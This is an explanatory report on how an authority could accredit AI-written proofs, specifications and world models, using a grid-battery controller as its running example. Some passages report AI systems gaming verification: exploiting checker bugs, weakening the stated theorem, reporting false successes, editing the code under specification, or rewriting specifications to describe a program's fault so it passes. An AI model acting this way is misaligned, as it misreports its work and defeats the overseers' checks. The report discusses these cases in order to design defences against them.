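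Proofs written by an AI give a further reason to use several kernels. The argument for certifying algorithms is that the solver and the checker rarely fail together. If a solver gives a wrong answer once in a thousand runs, and its checker misses one bad certificate in a thousand, then only one run in a million produces an undetected error. This assumes that the solver isn't searching for bad certificates that the checker will accept. Developers who train an AI system on whether the checker accepts its proofs may be rewarding that search, and exploiting a rare bug in the checker could become the easiest way to get a proof accepted. The authority should therefore test the checker as it would test software that faces a determined attacker.

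Axioms are the statements that a proof may use without proving them. Lean has three standard ones, which mathematicians use routinely, but an author can add more. A proof that included "the disturbance never exceeds one degree" as an axiom would pass the kernel, and a reader who looked only at the final theorem might not notice the assumption. An author can also leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry". Lean can list, in seconds, every axiom and gap on which a theorem depends.

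Some shortcuts enlarge the trust base less visibly. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) lists among its trusted parts two proof methods that run compiled code for some calculations. An error in that code could let a false statement pass. An authority could refuse such methods, but checking would then be slower and some proofs might become impractical.

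### The exact theorem

A kernel checks that a proof establishes the theorem stated in the file. Somebody must still check that this is the theorem the authority asked for. An AI system that can edit the file might find it easier to weaken the theorem than to prove the original.

*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes an AI system that wrote proofs for two cryptographic libraries, and reports false successes along the way. The developers responded with automatic checks that reject any change that weakens the claim, enlarges the trust base or breaks another part of the library. The AI may write only the interior of the proof, and everything must pass the checks again against unchanged contracts that people wrote. The developers concluded that rules for such systems work only when software enforces them, and an accrediting authority has good reason to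 enforce its own rules the same way.

It is probably safest for the authority to save its own copy of the theorem and the world model before the search begins. When the proof arrives, the authority runs the checker on its own computer and compares the proved theorem with the saved copy. Anthropic did something similar after a team of AI agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in just under two weeks. A comparison program confirmed that the agents had proved the same statement as the one in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and had used only the three standard axioms.

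Mathematicians had long agreed on the right statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. Most software has no such agreed statement to prove, and the statement may be long. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of libsignal, the code behind the Signal messaging protocol. The agents generated about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 trusted lines of specifications and processor description, so a reviewer has one line to read for every 250 lines of proof. But 26,000 lines would still fill roughly 500 printed pages, and an AI agent working under human guidance wrote the specifications. A proof checker cannot determine whether the specifications express what people meant, so they must be assessed separately.

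### The link to the deployed system

A proof is about a mathematical object, but the authority is accrediting a system that runs. For software, the gap between the two usually arises in the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), on security software that AI agents wrote and proved correct, lists compilation errors among the remaining risks because the software's compiler is not verified. Such an error could cause the running program to violate a guarantee that holds for the source code.

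One remedy is to prove the theorem about the machine instructions. Anthropic and Theorem did this, as did Chaudhuri and colleagues. The proofs for seL4, an operating-system kernel, also extend to the binary code, and its developers list their remaining assumptions on a separate page. That page would be a good place for an authority to start its review.

The authority then needs to know that the file on the device is the file the proof covers. a16z crypto's *Formal verification of field kernels* describes a strict way to check this for a few short cryptographic routines. The proof assistant loads the compiled code and stops if any byte differs from the expected version. When developers change a routine on purpose, they must update the expected bytes from the reviewed instructions. If they copied the bytes from the new compiled file instead, the check would pass whatever the file contained.

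Even when a program's bytes match those in the proof, the guarantee depends on the program's environment. Leip describes a proof that covers an x86 program from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. The theorem assumes that the program runs on a specific processor, that nothing outside interferes with it, and that Linux doesn't refuse certain requests for memory. It also allows the program to crash during start-up, before its main part begins. These are reasonable limits for a research preview, but an authority would have to check each one against the real installation.

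The proof may also cover only part of the product. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the Signal proof covers a test program for one-to-one conversations, not all of libsignal. The Ethereum Foundation gives a similar warning about SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces short proofs that a program ran correctly. Formal verification had established strong security properties for parts of it, but people later found gaps beyond the known limitations.

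In one experiment with AI-written software, the faults found were in code that the proofs didn't cover. Ten AI agents had built lean-zip, a version of zlib, and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how its author removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified, and then had Claude attack the program. In more than 105 million test runs, Claude found no memory fault in the application code, but it found a way to crash the archive reader, which nobody had verified. It also found a serious memory bug in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger either fault.

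The proved code held up well under attack, and both bugs were in places that the theorem did not cover. A user who had heard only that lean-zip was "verified" would have been exposed to both. An accreditation decision should therefore list which parts the proof covers and which it doesn't.

Comparing bytes can confirm that the controller runs the software covered by the proof, but not that the battery still behaves as the proof assumes. The factor 0.9 in the temperature equation depends on both. If it rose to 0.92, a disturbance of one degree could push the deviation toward 12.5 degrees, past the limit. A byte check would catch a software update that caused this by making the controller less responsive, but if ageing cells caused it, the bytes would still match and only measurements would reveal the change.

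### Guarantees from sampling

Many world models will be too complicated for a proof like the battery's, and developers may instead offer evidence from random sampling, such as simulating the controller many times and counting how often the battery overheats. If N independent runs produce no failure, the probability of failure in a run is at most about 3/N, with 95% confidence. Supporting a limit of one in a thousand therefore takes about three thousand runs without a failure, and a limit of one in a billion takes about three billion.

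Evidence from simulated runs gives an authority more to check than a proof does. The simulated disturbances must follow the right probabilities, the runs must be independent, and the developer must report all of them. Suppose a controller fails once in a thousand runs on average. A batch of 1,000 runs will still have no failures about 37% of the time, so a developer who tries five batches has about a 90% chance of getting at least one failure-free batch to submit. An AI system that keeps working until its results look good could do this without anyone intending to cheat. The authority can prevent it by fixing the controller and the number of runs in advance and then choosing the random numbers itself. A proof needs no such precautions, because earlier failed attempts don't affect whether it is valid.

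Sampling can also miss the dangerous case. If the battery's disturbance each minute is independent and equally likely to take any value between −1.5 and 1.5 degrees, a battery that starts at its target has less than a one in 80 million chance of being 12 degrees too hot at any given minute. A simulation of a million minutes would almost certainly show no breach. But real disturbances are seldom independent. A heatwave or a failing fan can push the temperature the same way for hours, and 16 minutes at the full 1.5 degrees can take the battery from its target past the limit. The earlier proof did not assume independence, so the only question was whether the disturbance could exceed the stated bound.

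Sampling works on models that no one knows how to analyse, and it gives a probability where a worst-case proof might rule out every useful controller. Some probabilistic limits also have proofs. The figure of one in 80 million comes from a calculation rather than a simulation, and a proof checker could check it. A checked proof would be evidence at level 9 of the verifier scale that Dalrymple and colleagues propose.

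Levels 6 and 7 of that scale are harder to accredit because they offer only asymptotic convergence, meaning that the answers would become correct if the method ran forever. For example, a method might explore possible states of the battery one after another, with a one in ten million chance at each step of moving from "fan working" to "fan broken". After a million steps, there is about a 90% chance that it has never reached a state with a broken fan. Its estimates may have looked stable for most of that time, so stability is poor evidence that it has finished. The convergence theorem is true, but it gives no limit on the error after a million steps.

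An authority would need a bound on a finite run, which level 8 adds. ARIA's original thesis would have accepted a level 7 method. For such a method, the authority could ask the developer to prove how quickly it converges on the particular world model. A small program could check that proof, but for a complicated model the proof may be as hard to find as a direct proof of safety.

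## Judging a specification written by AI

A specification is harder to check than a proof. Engineers can test code against a specification, but they can test the specification only against what the user wants, which exists only in the user's head (Lahiri, 2026, *Intent Formalization*). For a grid battery, it isn't even clear who the user is, since the owner, the grid operator and the neighbours may want different things.

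Tests make a specification easier to judge because people can assess particular cases more readily than a page of logic. An engineer who cannot read the formula can still say whether a battery should be allowed to run with one cell at 72 °C.

### Ways a specification can fail

A program's specification usually has a precondition, which states which inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which states what must be true of the output. For a program that sorts a list of numbers, a first attempt at the postcondition might be that no number in the output is smaller than the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The postcondition must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

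That specification is too weak. It can also fail in other ways:

| Failure | Sorting a list | Grid battery | Effect on proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Requires the largest number first | Limits the temperature of the air instead of the battery | Good programs can fail and bad ones can pass |
| Too weak | Requires order but not the same numbers | Limits only the average temperature | Some bad programs pass |
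| Too strong | Requires each number to be larger than the last, so lists with repeats fail | Limits the temperature to 40 °C, below the normal target of 43 °C | Good programs fail |
| Inconsistent | Assumes that the list is empty and has a first number | Assumes that the air is always below 30 °C and sometimes above 35 °C | Every program passes |
| Vacuous | Applies only to lists with fewer than zero numbers | Applies only while the sensor reports itself healthy, and the sensor reports a fault above 50 °C | Every program passes |
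| Misled | Copies a bug that drops repeated numbers | Allows 60 °C because the controller's code does | The faulty program passes |

One specification can have several of these faults. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) describes a specification that an AI wrote for a Java program that swaps capital and small letters and leaves other characters alone. The postcondition is too weak because it requires only that a small letter become some capital letter, so a program that turned every small letter into "Q" would pass. The precondition is too strong because it excludes characters such as "+", which the program handles correctly. Repairing the specification therefore requires strengthening the postcondition and weakening the precondition.

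A precondition that is too strong reduces what the proof covers, even though it can look like caution. In the extreme case, the assumptions contradict each other, so no situation satisfies them and the proof covers nothing. Misu and colleagues found this in Houdini, an older tool that proposes many clauses from templates and deletes those that a verifier refutes. The verifier never refutes a precondition, so contradictory ones accumulate. Houdini had the highest pass rate in the study, at 94% on one set of programs, but in 91% of its accepted specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition rejected every valid input. Contradictory requirements do less harm than contradictory assumptions, because no program can meet them and engineers soon notice.

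Whether a specification is vacuous can depend on the system as well as the wording. The rule "while the sensor reports itself healthy, its reading must stay below 55 °C" constrains the battery with most sensors. But if the sensor's software reports a fault whenever the reading passes 50 °C, nothing the battery does can break the rule. A second rule could fix this by requiring the current to drop to zero within a minute of any reported fault. *LASA* (2025) gives a similar example from chip design, in which a rule about what a counter does when it is above 1 never applies if the counter is stuck at 0 or 1.

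Even a faithful formal translation of a written rule can be vacuous. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) examines formal versions of written rules about who may use which documents and services. One rule restricted "Registered Private Receivers", but all 16 private receivers in the system were unregistered, so three independent formalisations of the rule restricted nobody. Of 113 clauses, 12 were vacuous, and all 12 passed the original check, which tested only whether clauses blocked legitimate requests.

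A misled specification, which treats a bug in the program as intended behavior, is the failure most specific to AI authors that can see the program. For example, if a sorting program drops repeated numbers, the AI may infer from the code that each value should appear only once in the output. The program then passes the verification that was meant to expose the bug.

### Tests and what they miss

The simplest test of a specification uses cases whose right answers people already know. Lahiri recommends measuring soundness and completeness. A specification is sound on a set of tests if it accepts every correct input-output pair. To measure completeness, the tester alters correct outputs to make them wrong and calculates the share that the specification rejects.

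Suppose the input is [3, 1, 2] and the correct output is [1, 2, 3]. A tester might try five wrong outputs: [3, 1, 2], [1, 2, 4], [1, 1, 3], [1, 2] and the empty list. The specification that requires only that the output be in order accepts the correct output, so it is sound here, but it rejects only [3, 1, 2], so its completeness is 20%. Adding the missing clause, that the output must contain the same numbers as the input, raises completeness to 100%.

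A specification can get a perfect score and still accept a wrong output. One that requires order, the right length and the right total also rejects all five wrong outputs, but it accepts [2, 2, 2], a case the tester didn't think of. Lahiri adds that the wrong outputs should resemble mistakes that people and AI systems actually make, which is harder to arrange than random changes. Experience with testing programs shows that more cases help. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* reports that when researchers expanded the tests for HumanEval, a popular set of programming problems, about a third of the solutions that had passed the original tests failed the new ones.

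Some specifications contain clauses such as "for every possible list", which a computer cannot simply run. Misu and colleagues instead fix an input and output, then have a verifier try to prove that the specification accepts the pair and, separately, that it rejects it. If neither proof succeeds within five minutes, they exclude the pair. They score preconditions and postconditions separately, so a low score indicates which clause needs repair. Their combined postcondition score agreed with two human raters' overall judgement on 67 of 100 specifications. An authority could therefore use such a score to find suspect specifications, but the score would be a poor basis for accepting one.

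Testers can also alter the program instead of its output. They make many slightly faulty copies, called mutants, and count how many fail verification against the specification. The letter-swapping specification caught 36% of 33 mutants, an empty specification caught 9%, and an exact one caught 94%, missing only two mutants that behaved just like the original. The empty specification scored above zero because the verifier failed to complete an unrelated check on some mutants. In a sample of 55 specifications, Misu and colleagues found that only 27% of the apparent catches came from a postcondition that ruled out the mutant's behaviour. Most of the others were timeouts or unrelated failures. An authority should count a mutant as caught only when verification fails because the mutant violates the specification.

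A proof of equivalence covers every case at once. If a trusted reference specification exists, a prover can try to show that the new specification accepts exactly the same behaviour. This would expose [2, 2, 2] even if nobody had thought of it. But *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that a failed proof is ambiguous, because either the specification or the prover may be at fault. It reports a success rate of only 0.6% on a benchmark that required such proofs along with a verified program. Better provers will reduce this problem, but they won't settle which specification is right when two differ. *VerusEval* (2026) notes that a failed comparison shows the direction of the difference, but the defect may lie in the reference.

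The larger problem is that an authority will seldom have a reference specification where it needs one. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* contrasts compilers, which engineers have specified and verified, with web browsers, whose correct behavior nobody can state formally. According to Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum*, a formal specification for a messy real-world application is often harder and longer to write than the program. A regulator that already had a trusted formal specification for the battery would not need the AI's, so AI authorship is most useful where there is nothing to compare the result with.

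Partial references are more common. Engineers may not have a full specification of safe operation but may agree that no cell should exceed 55 °C. A prover can then try to show that the new specification rejects every possible recording in which a cell exceeds that limit. For the rule about averages, it would instead find a counterexample, such as four cells at 40, 40, 40 and 72 °C, whose average is 48 °C. This method covers all cases, but only for the one property.

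Translating a specification back into plain language is a way to check it without a reference. A second AI system describes the formal specification in words, and a person compares the description with the original request. This takes little effort, and it lets people who cannot read logic take part. It works least well when a fault comes from how clauses interact. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formal theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, functions used in optics. A reviewer of the back-translation judged the theorem faithful. Each of its assumptions may have sounded right on its own, but together they contradicted each other.

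The project then added an automatic test for this. The checker replaces the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary statement and runs the same proof again. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other. For the battery, an authority could also require an example recording that satisfies every assumption and triggers every conditional rule. A small program could check the recording, much as it checks a proof certificate. This would catch the contradictory weather assumptions, and also the sensor rule if the recording has to show a healthy sensor reading above 55 °C.

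The remaining test is useful when the request is ambiguous. A program searches for an input on which two candidate specifications, or programs written to meet them, give different results, and a person decides which result is right. Lahiri describes TiCoder, which does this for programs. If a user requests code that finds the shared elements of two lists, TiCoder might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user answers no, TiCoder rules out every candidate that keeps repeats. In a study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% of the time with it.

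In the battery example, the recording with one cell at 72 °C would distinguish a rule about the average temperature from one about the hottest cell. But the search misses any mistake that all the candidates share, such as the one in all three formalisations of the rule about private receivers.

### What the 2026 studies found

Studies of AI-written specifications mostly concern short programs, for which researchers can obtain right answers. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, come closest to an authority's situation because they did not assume that the program was correct. They collected 1,403 human-written C programs for 500 programming-contest problems, and 903 of the programs gave wrong answers. Three AI models received each problem with a program, without being told whether the program worked, and wrote a specification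 for a verifier to check.

A faithful specification should make a faulty program fail verification. To find out why each program passed or failed, Wang and colleagues ran up to 40 contest tests per specification and recorded whether it accepted wrong answers or rejected right ones. Adding up the three models' results gives 2,709 attempts on faulty programs:

| Result on a faulty program | Attempts | Share |
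|---|---|---|
| Faithful specification, and the program failed | 676 | 25% |
| Wrong specification, and the program failed anyway | 368 | 14% |
| Misled specification, and the program passed | 111 | 4% |
| Weak specification, and the program passed | 74 | 3% |
| Valid syntax, but the tests could not classify the result | 501 | 18% |
| Invalid syntax | 979 | 36% |

Only 7% of attempts let a faulty program through, but most of the others failed for reasons unrelated to finding the bug. Among the attempts that let the program through, misled specifications outnumbered weak ones, by 27 to 6 for GPT-5.5, the strongest of the three models. These labels are approximate, since they agreed only moderately with human analysis. The researchers had also switched off the models' extended reasoning.

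Wang and colleagues let the models revise their specifications for up to three rounds after seeing the verifier's output, but this did not reliably help. On faulty programs, GPT-5.5's rate of faithful specifications peaked after one round and then fell. When a faulty program fails verification, a model can remove the error message by changing the specification to describe the fault. An authority could prevent this by requiring the AI to write the specification from the requirement alone, before it sees any program.

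With this precaution, fewer specifications of correct programs pass verification. In the study, 9% passed when the models were given the requirement and the program's interface, against 23% when they were given only the code. Part of that gap is due to the difficulty of the proofs. In one problem, the requirement defined a shape step by step and the program used a short formula. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 copied the formula into the specification, and the verifier accepted it immediately. When it was also given the requirement, it followed the step-by-step definition, and the verifier could not prove that the program's formula agreed with it. The second specification was arguably better evidence, although it counted as a failure. This difficulty is a smaller obstacle for AI provers that can handle much longer proofs than the study's automatic verifier could.

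A verifier can accept a specification that is a poor description of what the program should do. Misu and colleagues collected 14,936 specifications of Java programs that a verifier had accepted, generated by six AI models and two older tools. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, and in 5.6% the model had changed the code it was supposed to specify. Only 35.6% accepted at least three quarters of the correct outputs and rejected at least three quarters of the wrong ones, a lenient standard for safety-critical systems.

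*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gap. It reproduced an earlier system for writing verified Python programs, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the model. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the model's attempts on HumanEval. Of those, 94.7% had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a definition in the separate specification file.

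These figures are better evidence of how people report results than of what the model could do. The example in the prompt had no postcondition, and the model imitated it. Vempaty and colleagues also point out that a missing reference to the specification file doesn't prove vacuity, because a postcondition can be good without one. But a buyer who heard only that 99% of the programs were "verified" would have badly misunderstood what the verifier had checked.

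They also tested their own system, which requires every specification to use such a reference. Among fully verified Rust programs, 124 of 1,080 (11.5%) failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed them on another. Some of these failures may come from translation between languages or from faulty tests. Of the 1,316 programs that passed the hidden tests on the second benchmark, only 535 (41%) had specifications that also passed a separate check of preconditions and postconditions. This matters to an authority that plans to reuse a specification, because a good program can have a poor specification, and the next program verified against it may be worse.

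Yang and colleagues tried to measure the quality of specifications separately from the difficulty of proofs. Researchers wrote reference specifications for all 164 HumanEval problems. Six AI models then wrote their own, which the team tested on an average of 756 correct cases and ten wrong ones per problem. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote 46 specifications (28%) that passed every test, while the weakest wrote two.

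The 28% looks less poor beside the human result, since only 50 of the 164 expert-written specifications (about 30%) passed all the correct cases with the same AI prover. The remaining failures may reflect the prover's limits more than flaws in either set of specifications. The test of wrong cases was also fairly lenient, because an AI judge first decided whether the specification accepted each one, and the team sought a proof only if the judge answered yes.

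TLA+ is a language for describing how distributed systems, such as cloud databases, move from one state to another, so a TLA+ specification is closer to a world model. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 30 language models write such specifications from 26 descriptions. For the 25 open-weight models, no style of prompt produced valid syntax in more than 26.6% of attempts, and at most 8.6% of attempts passed a model checker, which examines every reachable state of a small version of the system. GPT-5 wrote valid syntax every time and passed the model checker on 7 of the 26 descriptions.

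The study is weak evidence for or against faithfulness. With three of the four prompt styles, no open-weight model passed the checker, but over 97% of those failures came from the test set-up, such as missing files. A specification that passes can still describe a different system from the one in the text.

Yang's and Bisharat's teams used models that are now at least a year old, so their success rates probably understate what current systems can do. The kinds of failure they found are likely to last longer, because an AI can still get a verifier's approval by writing an easy specification. Misu and colleagues changed that incentive by giving coding agents their test scores as they wrote, then judged the results on cases the agents had never seen. With the scores, OpenAI's Codex reached the standard of three quarters on 75% of tasks instead of 60% on one benchmark, and on 41% instead of 25%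 on a harder one. Fewer of the agents' specifications passed verification, presumably because stronger specifications are harder to prove.

These benchmarks also expect a specification to determine the output completely. A sorting specification should do that, but a battery's safety specification may allow thousands of charging schedules as long as none is dangerous. The useful measure for an authority is the share of dangerous behaviour that the specification rejects, which none of the five studies measured.

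### Proofs of the wrong theorem

Mathematicians have met the same difficulty with problems whose statements experts had studied for years. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, formally proved problem 124 in a well-known online list of Paul Erdős's questions. The mathematician Boris Alexeev had given Aristotle a formal statement of the problem from a public collection. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao's explanation that Erdős had left out a key condition in this version of the problem, and that without it the answer followed from a known result called Brown's criterion. Nobody had noticed this until Aristotle found the proof within hours.

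The formal version had an error of its own. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes the collection, reports that the statement initially included an unintended assumption, although Aristotle's proof did not use it. The proof was correct, but it settled an easier question than the one mathematicians cared about. Nguyễn (2025) started a Lean forum thread, *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, by asking whether the result was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody first had to confirm the statement.

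The collection holds 7,559 statements, and its contributors have fixed 291 that did not mean what they should. About 83% of these mistranslated an accurate text. The others include statements based on texts that left a convention unstated or were themselves wrong, as with problem 124. Comparing a statement with its original text cannot reveal a mistake in that text, so an authority that checks an AI's specification against a written safety requirement also has to check the requirement.

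Such errors do not always occur. *OEIS Open* (2026) reports that people reviewed all 44 conjectures that an earlier AI system had resolved from an encyclopedia of number sequences, and found none misstated. But *h1* (2026) lists eight results by an AI prover, two of which first required corrections to the formal statement. One statement applied a property to a graph instead of to its complement, which connects exactly the points that the original graph leaves unconnected.

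AI provers are also good at finding these mistakes. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures regularly run a prover on both the statements and their negations, and mainly discover faulty statements when they inspect the results. A surprisingly easy proof suggests that a statement may be faulty. The maintainers also attach small theorems with known answers to new definitions, and these make up 36% of the collection. An authority could test a specification similarly by asking a prover to show that some obviously dangerous controller satisfies it. A proof would show that the specification is too weak, but failure to find one would be only mild evidence that it is strong.

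### Evidence for a narrow use

For the battery, an authority could ask for the following:

1. The AI writes the specification from an agreed requirement, and the authority saves a copy before anybody shows the AI a controller.
2. The developer supplies a recording that satisfies every assumption, and examples that trigger each conditional rule.
3. A proof shows that the specification rejects every recording in which any cell passes 55 °C, along with any other property that engineers can state simply.
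4. The authority tests the specification on recordings that the developer has never seen, including normal operation, past accidents and faults that engineers caused on purpose.
5. A search compares the specification with other candidates, and engineers rule on the cases where they differ.

The 3/N bound used for simulated runs also applies to the fourth item, so a specification that rejects all of 300 dangerous recordings would accept at most about 1% of such recordings. This holds only for dangers that arise in the same way as those in the sample, so it doesn't cover a kind of fire that nobody has recorded. If the specification accepts even one dangerous recording, it has a definite fault and the authority should send it back, however high its average score.

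The authority should tolerate false alarms more readily, because rejecting a safe schedule costs the owner money but usually leaves the neighbours no worse off. It could agree a limit on these rejections with the owner and the grid operator, who would also have to consider what happens if the battery shuts down when the grid needs it.

This evidence could reasonably support accepting a specification of perhaps a dozen lines for one battery design with named sensors and a list of known hazards. The case is stronger if the specification adds a limit on top of existing protection, such as a thermal cut-out that works without software, because a weak specification then leaves the battery about as safe as before. If the owner wants to remove the cut-out on the grounds that a proof makes it unnecessary, the specification has to cover the unrecorded fires as well, and tests alone cannot show that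 it does.

For a rule such as "do not endanger the neighbours", the authority could not confidently assemble the test set, because people would disagree about which cases count as danger. It would first have to replace the rule with measurable limits on heat, smoke and gas. The AI could help draft those limits, but the tests would then concern only the limits and would not show whether they protect the neighbours.

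## Judging a world model built by AI

A limit on the battery's heat is of little use without a world model that predicts when the battery will exceed it. The authority can check a world model against the world, which it couldn't do with the specification. Engineers can run the battery, measure its temperature and compare it with the predictions. But they can only take measurements in the conditions that occur while they are watching, and owners want the guarantee to cover conditions nobody has seen yet.

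### Fit for a use, not true

The proof assumes that the fans will remove 10 kW per degree on every afternoon the battery ever runs, but measurements cover only some of those afternoons. Different models can also fit the same measurements. The single-lump heating equation leaves out thermal runaway, in which lithium-ion cells generate their own heat once they get hot enough. That heat is close to zero in normal operation, so models with and without it would match the operating record equally well. After a cell overheats, the model that includes it predicts a fire, while the other predicts that the battery cools as soon as the current stops.

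The equation is therefore false as a general description of batteries, but it may be good enough for keeping a healthy one below 55 °C. The original proof left a margin of five degrees, so a prediction that was four degrees too low would do no harm. The same equation would be useless to a fire service that wanted to know how quickly a fire spreads between cells. Only the intended use determines how much inaccuracy is acceptable. Modellers simplify on purpose, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a more abstract model can make a specification easier to state and a proof easier to find, although it loses some accuracy.

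Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* bases the duty to validate a learned world model on how people use the model, not on the type of model. The duty might begin when the model's output moves physical equipment, informs a safety decision or supports a certification. On this view, validation has to come before use because one flawed model can undermine every system trained in it and every certificate that relies on it, without anyone noticing.

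The intended use also includes actions that nobody has tried. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, stresses that predicting what is likely to happen differs from predicting what would happen if somebody deliberately changed the conditions. Suppose the battery's operators have always charged it hard at night, when the air is cool, so that high current goes with a cool battery in their records. A model that learned only this correlation would predict later nights well, but it might also predict that a controller can cool a hot battery at noon by charging it harder. More records from the same operators would not expose the mistake, so the authority needs data from experiments in which engineers changed the current on purpose.

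### What an assessor can inspect

How much an assessor can find out without such experiments depends on the form of the model.

| | Learned black-box simulator | Distribution over causal models | Readable program written by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it consists of | A neural network trained to predict the next state | Many candidate accounts of cause and effect, each with a probability | Equations and rules in code, with random events where the outcome is uncertain |
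| What an assessor can read | The training data and the network's design, but no rules | The candidates, their probabilities and the starting assumptions | Every rule and constant |
| What an assessor can test | Predictions | Predictions, and the probability given to known hazards | Predictions, and each rule separately |
| What may stay hidden | Why it makes a prediction, and where it stops being reliable | Causes missing from every candidate | Causes the author left out, and where the constants came from |

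An assessor can check little about a black-box simulator except its predictions. Parmar (2026) explains in *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models* that such models hold safety-relevant information in long lists of numbers with no direct physical meaning. They also feed each prediction into the next one, so errors can build up. Suppose a simulator's prediction is 0.1 degrees too low every minute. If nine tenths of any deviation remains after a minute, as in the earlier temperature proof, the total error never exceeds one degree. If deviations instead grow by 5% a minute, as they might once cells start to heat themselves, the error passes 35 degrees within an hour. An authority should therefore test predictions over the whole period that the proof covers, because a good score for predictions one minute ahead may show very little about later errors.

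When a world model is a distribution over causal models, the assessor can question which theories it includes and how probable it makes each one. The usual way to build such a distribution is Bayesian induction, which starts with a probability for each theory and updates it as data arrive. Suppose the developer gives 90% to a theory in which the fans never fail and 10% to one in which a fan fails on one day in a thousand. After 100 days without a failure, the second theory still has a probability of 9.1%. Nearly all of that comes from the starting assumption, because 100 days are weak evidence about such a rare event. A theory that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the data, so the assessor should read the list of theories before looking at how well they fit.

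Exact Bayesian induction usually takes too much computation. Dalrymple and colleagues describe approximations, such as training a neural network to sample theories roughly in proportion to their probability. These approximations improve with more computation, but an authority again needs to know how large their error is when the computation stops. The main advantage of such a model is that it can represent uncertainty about an unfamiliar situation.

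A readable program is the easiest form of world model to examine. An engineer who finds a line that sets the cooling to 10 kW per degree can ask where the number came from, and can see that nothing in the program allows it to change. Dalrymple and colleagues expect such programs to be understandable by default if the language model learned from human-written code. But a readable program can still be wrong, and it is harder to notice a cause the program omits than one it gets wrong. The forms of world model also overlap, since the theories in a distribution can be programs.

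### Experiments with models written by AI

Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, had language models write world models of two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, from just a few observations. Each world model combines many small programs, called experts. Every expert assigns probabilities to what might happen next, and the world model multiplies them together, with a weight w as the exponent for each expert:

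P(outcome) ∝ p₁(outcome)^w₁ × p₂(outcome)^w₂ × …

This form makes a world model easy to extend, because a new expert can cover something that the others ignore. But a safety assessor would need to know that if one expert with a positive weight gives an outcome a probability of zero, the product is zero, whatever the other experts predict. In a battery model built this way, one expert with the rule "the fans never stop" would rule out fan failure, even if another expert described it correctly.

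Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested the models by having an agent use them to look ahead and plan its moves. The agent performed efficiently, and the models also worked on levels that were not among the observations. This is evidence of generalisation from very little data, in games with randomness and more complicated movement than the grid puzzles of earlier work. It is limited as evidence for a safety proof, because the new levels rearrange objects that still move by the same rules. An agent can also play well with a model that is wrong about events it seldom meets, but a safety proof depends on the model being right about those events.

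*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) uses a prompt to try to get generalisation from a language model. POMDPs are models in which an agent sees only part of the situation. According to the prompt, the samples are a few draws from an infinite range of layouts, the world model must work on new ones, and missing a rare case is usually worse than a small error about a common one. The instructions are to cover every plausible case, including those missing from the samples, and to give the shortest rule consistent with the data.

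For a safety model, these instructions can conflict. If the battery's log contains no fan failure, the shortest rule that fits the log is that cooling is constant. A good author would include fan failure anyway because it is plausible, but doing so doesn't improve the model's fit to the log. An authority could reasonably require an AI author to put coverage first and accept a longer program.

*Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) uses language models to write probabilistic programs for open-ended situations and compares the results with how people reason. That comparison is right for a theory of human thought but wrong for accreditation, because a program could match people's judgements about batteries, including their mistakes.

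A more useful test for the battery would withhold a whole type of condition. The AI could build its model from data with both fans running, and engineers could then switch one off and produce 100 kW of heat in 30 °C air. A model with cooling fixed at 10 kW per degree would predict that the battery settles at 40 °C, but with one fan off, cooling drops to 5 kW per degree and the battery settles at 50 °C. A ten-degree error is easy to detect, and the battery stays well below its limit during the test.

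### What existing rules ask of a model

Authorities were deciding whether to rely on models long before AI could write them. DoD asks for validation effort in proportion to the importance and risk of a model's use, and it divides the work by subject. For example, the Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on whether a model represents foreign forces accurately. Similarly, a world model that combined battery physics with operator behaviour could go to two validators, one for each subject.

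NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) contains 43 requirements and draws partly on the findings of the Columbia space shuttle accident board. It separates a model's capability from the credibility of a particular set of results. To judge capability, assessors consider where the data came from, verification, validation, technical review and how the developers managed the work. To judge results, they consider the inputs, the uncertainty and how much the answer changes when the assumptions change. This separation suits AI-built models because a sound battery model can still give a bad answer if someone enters the wrong weather.

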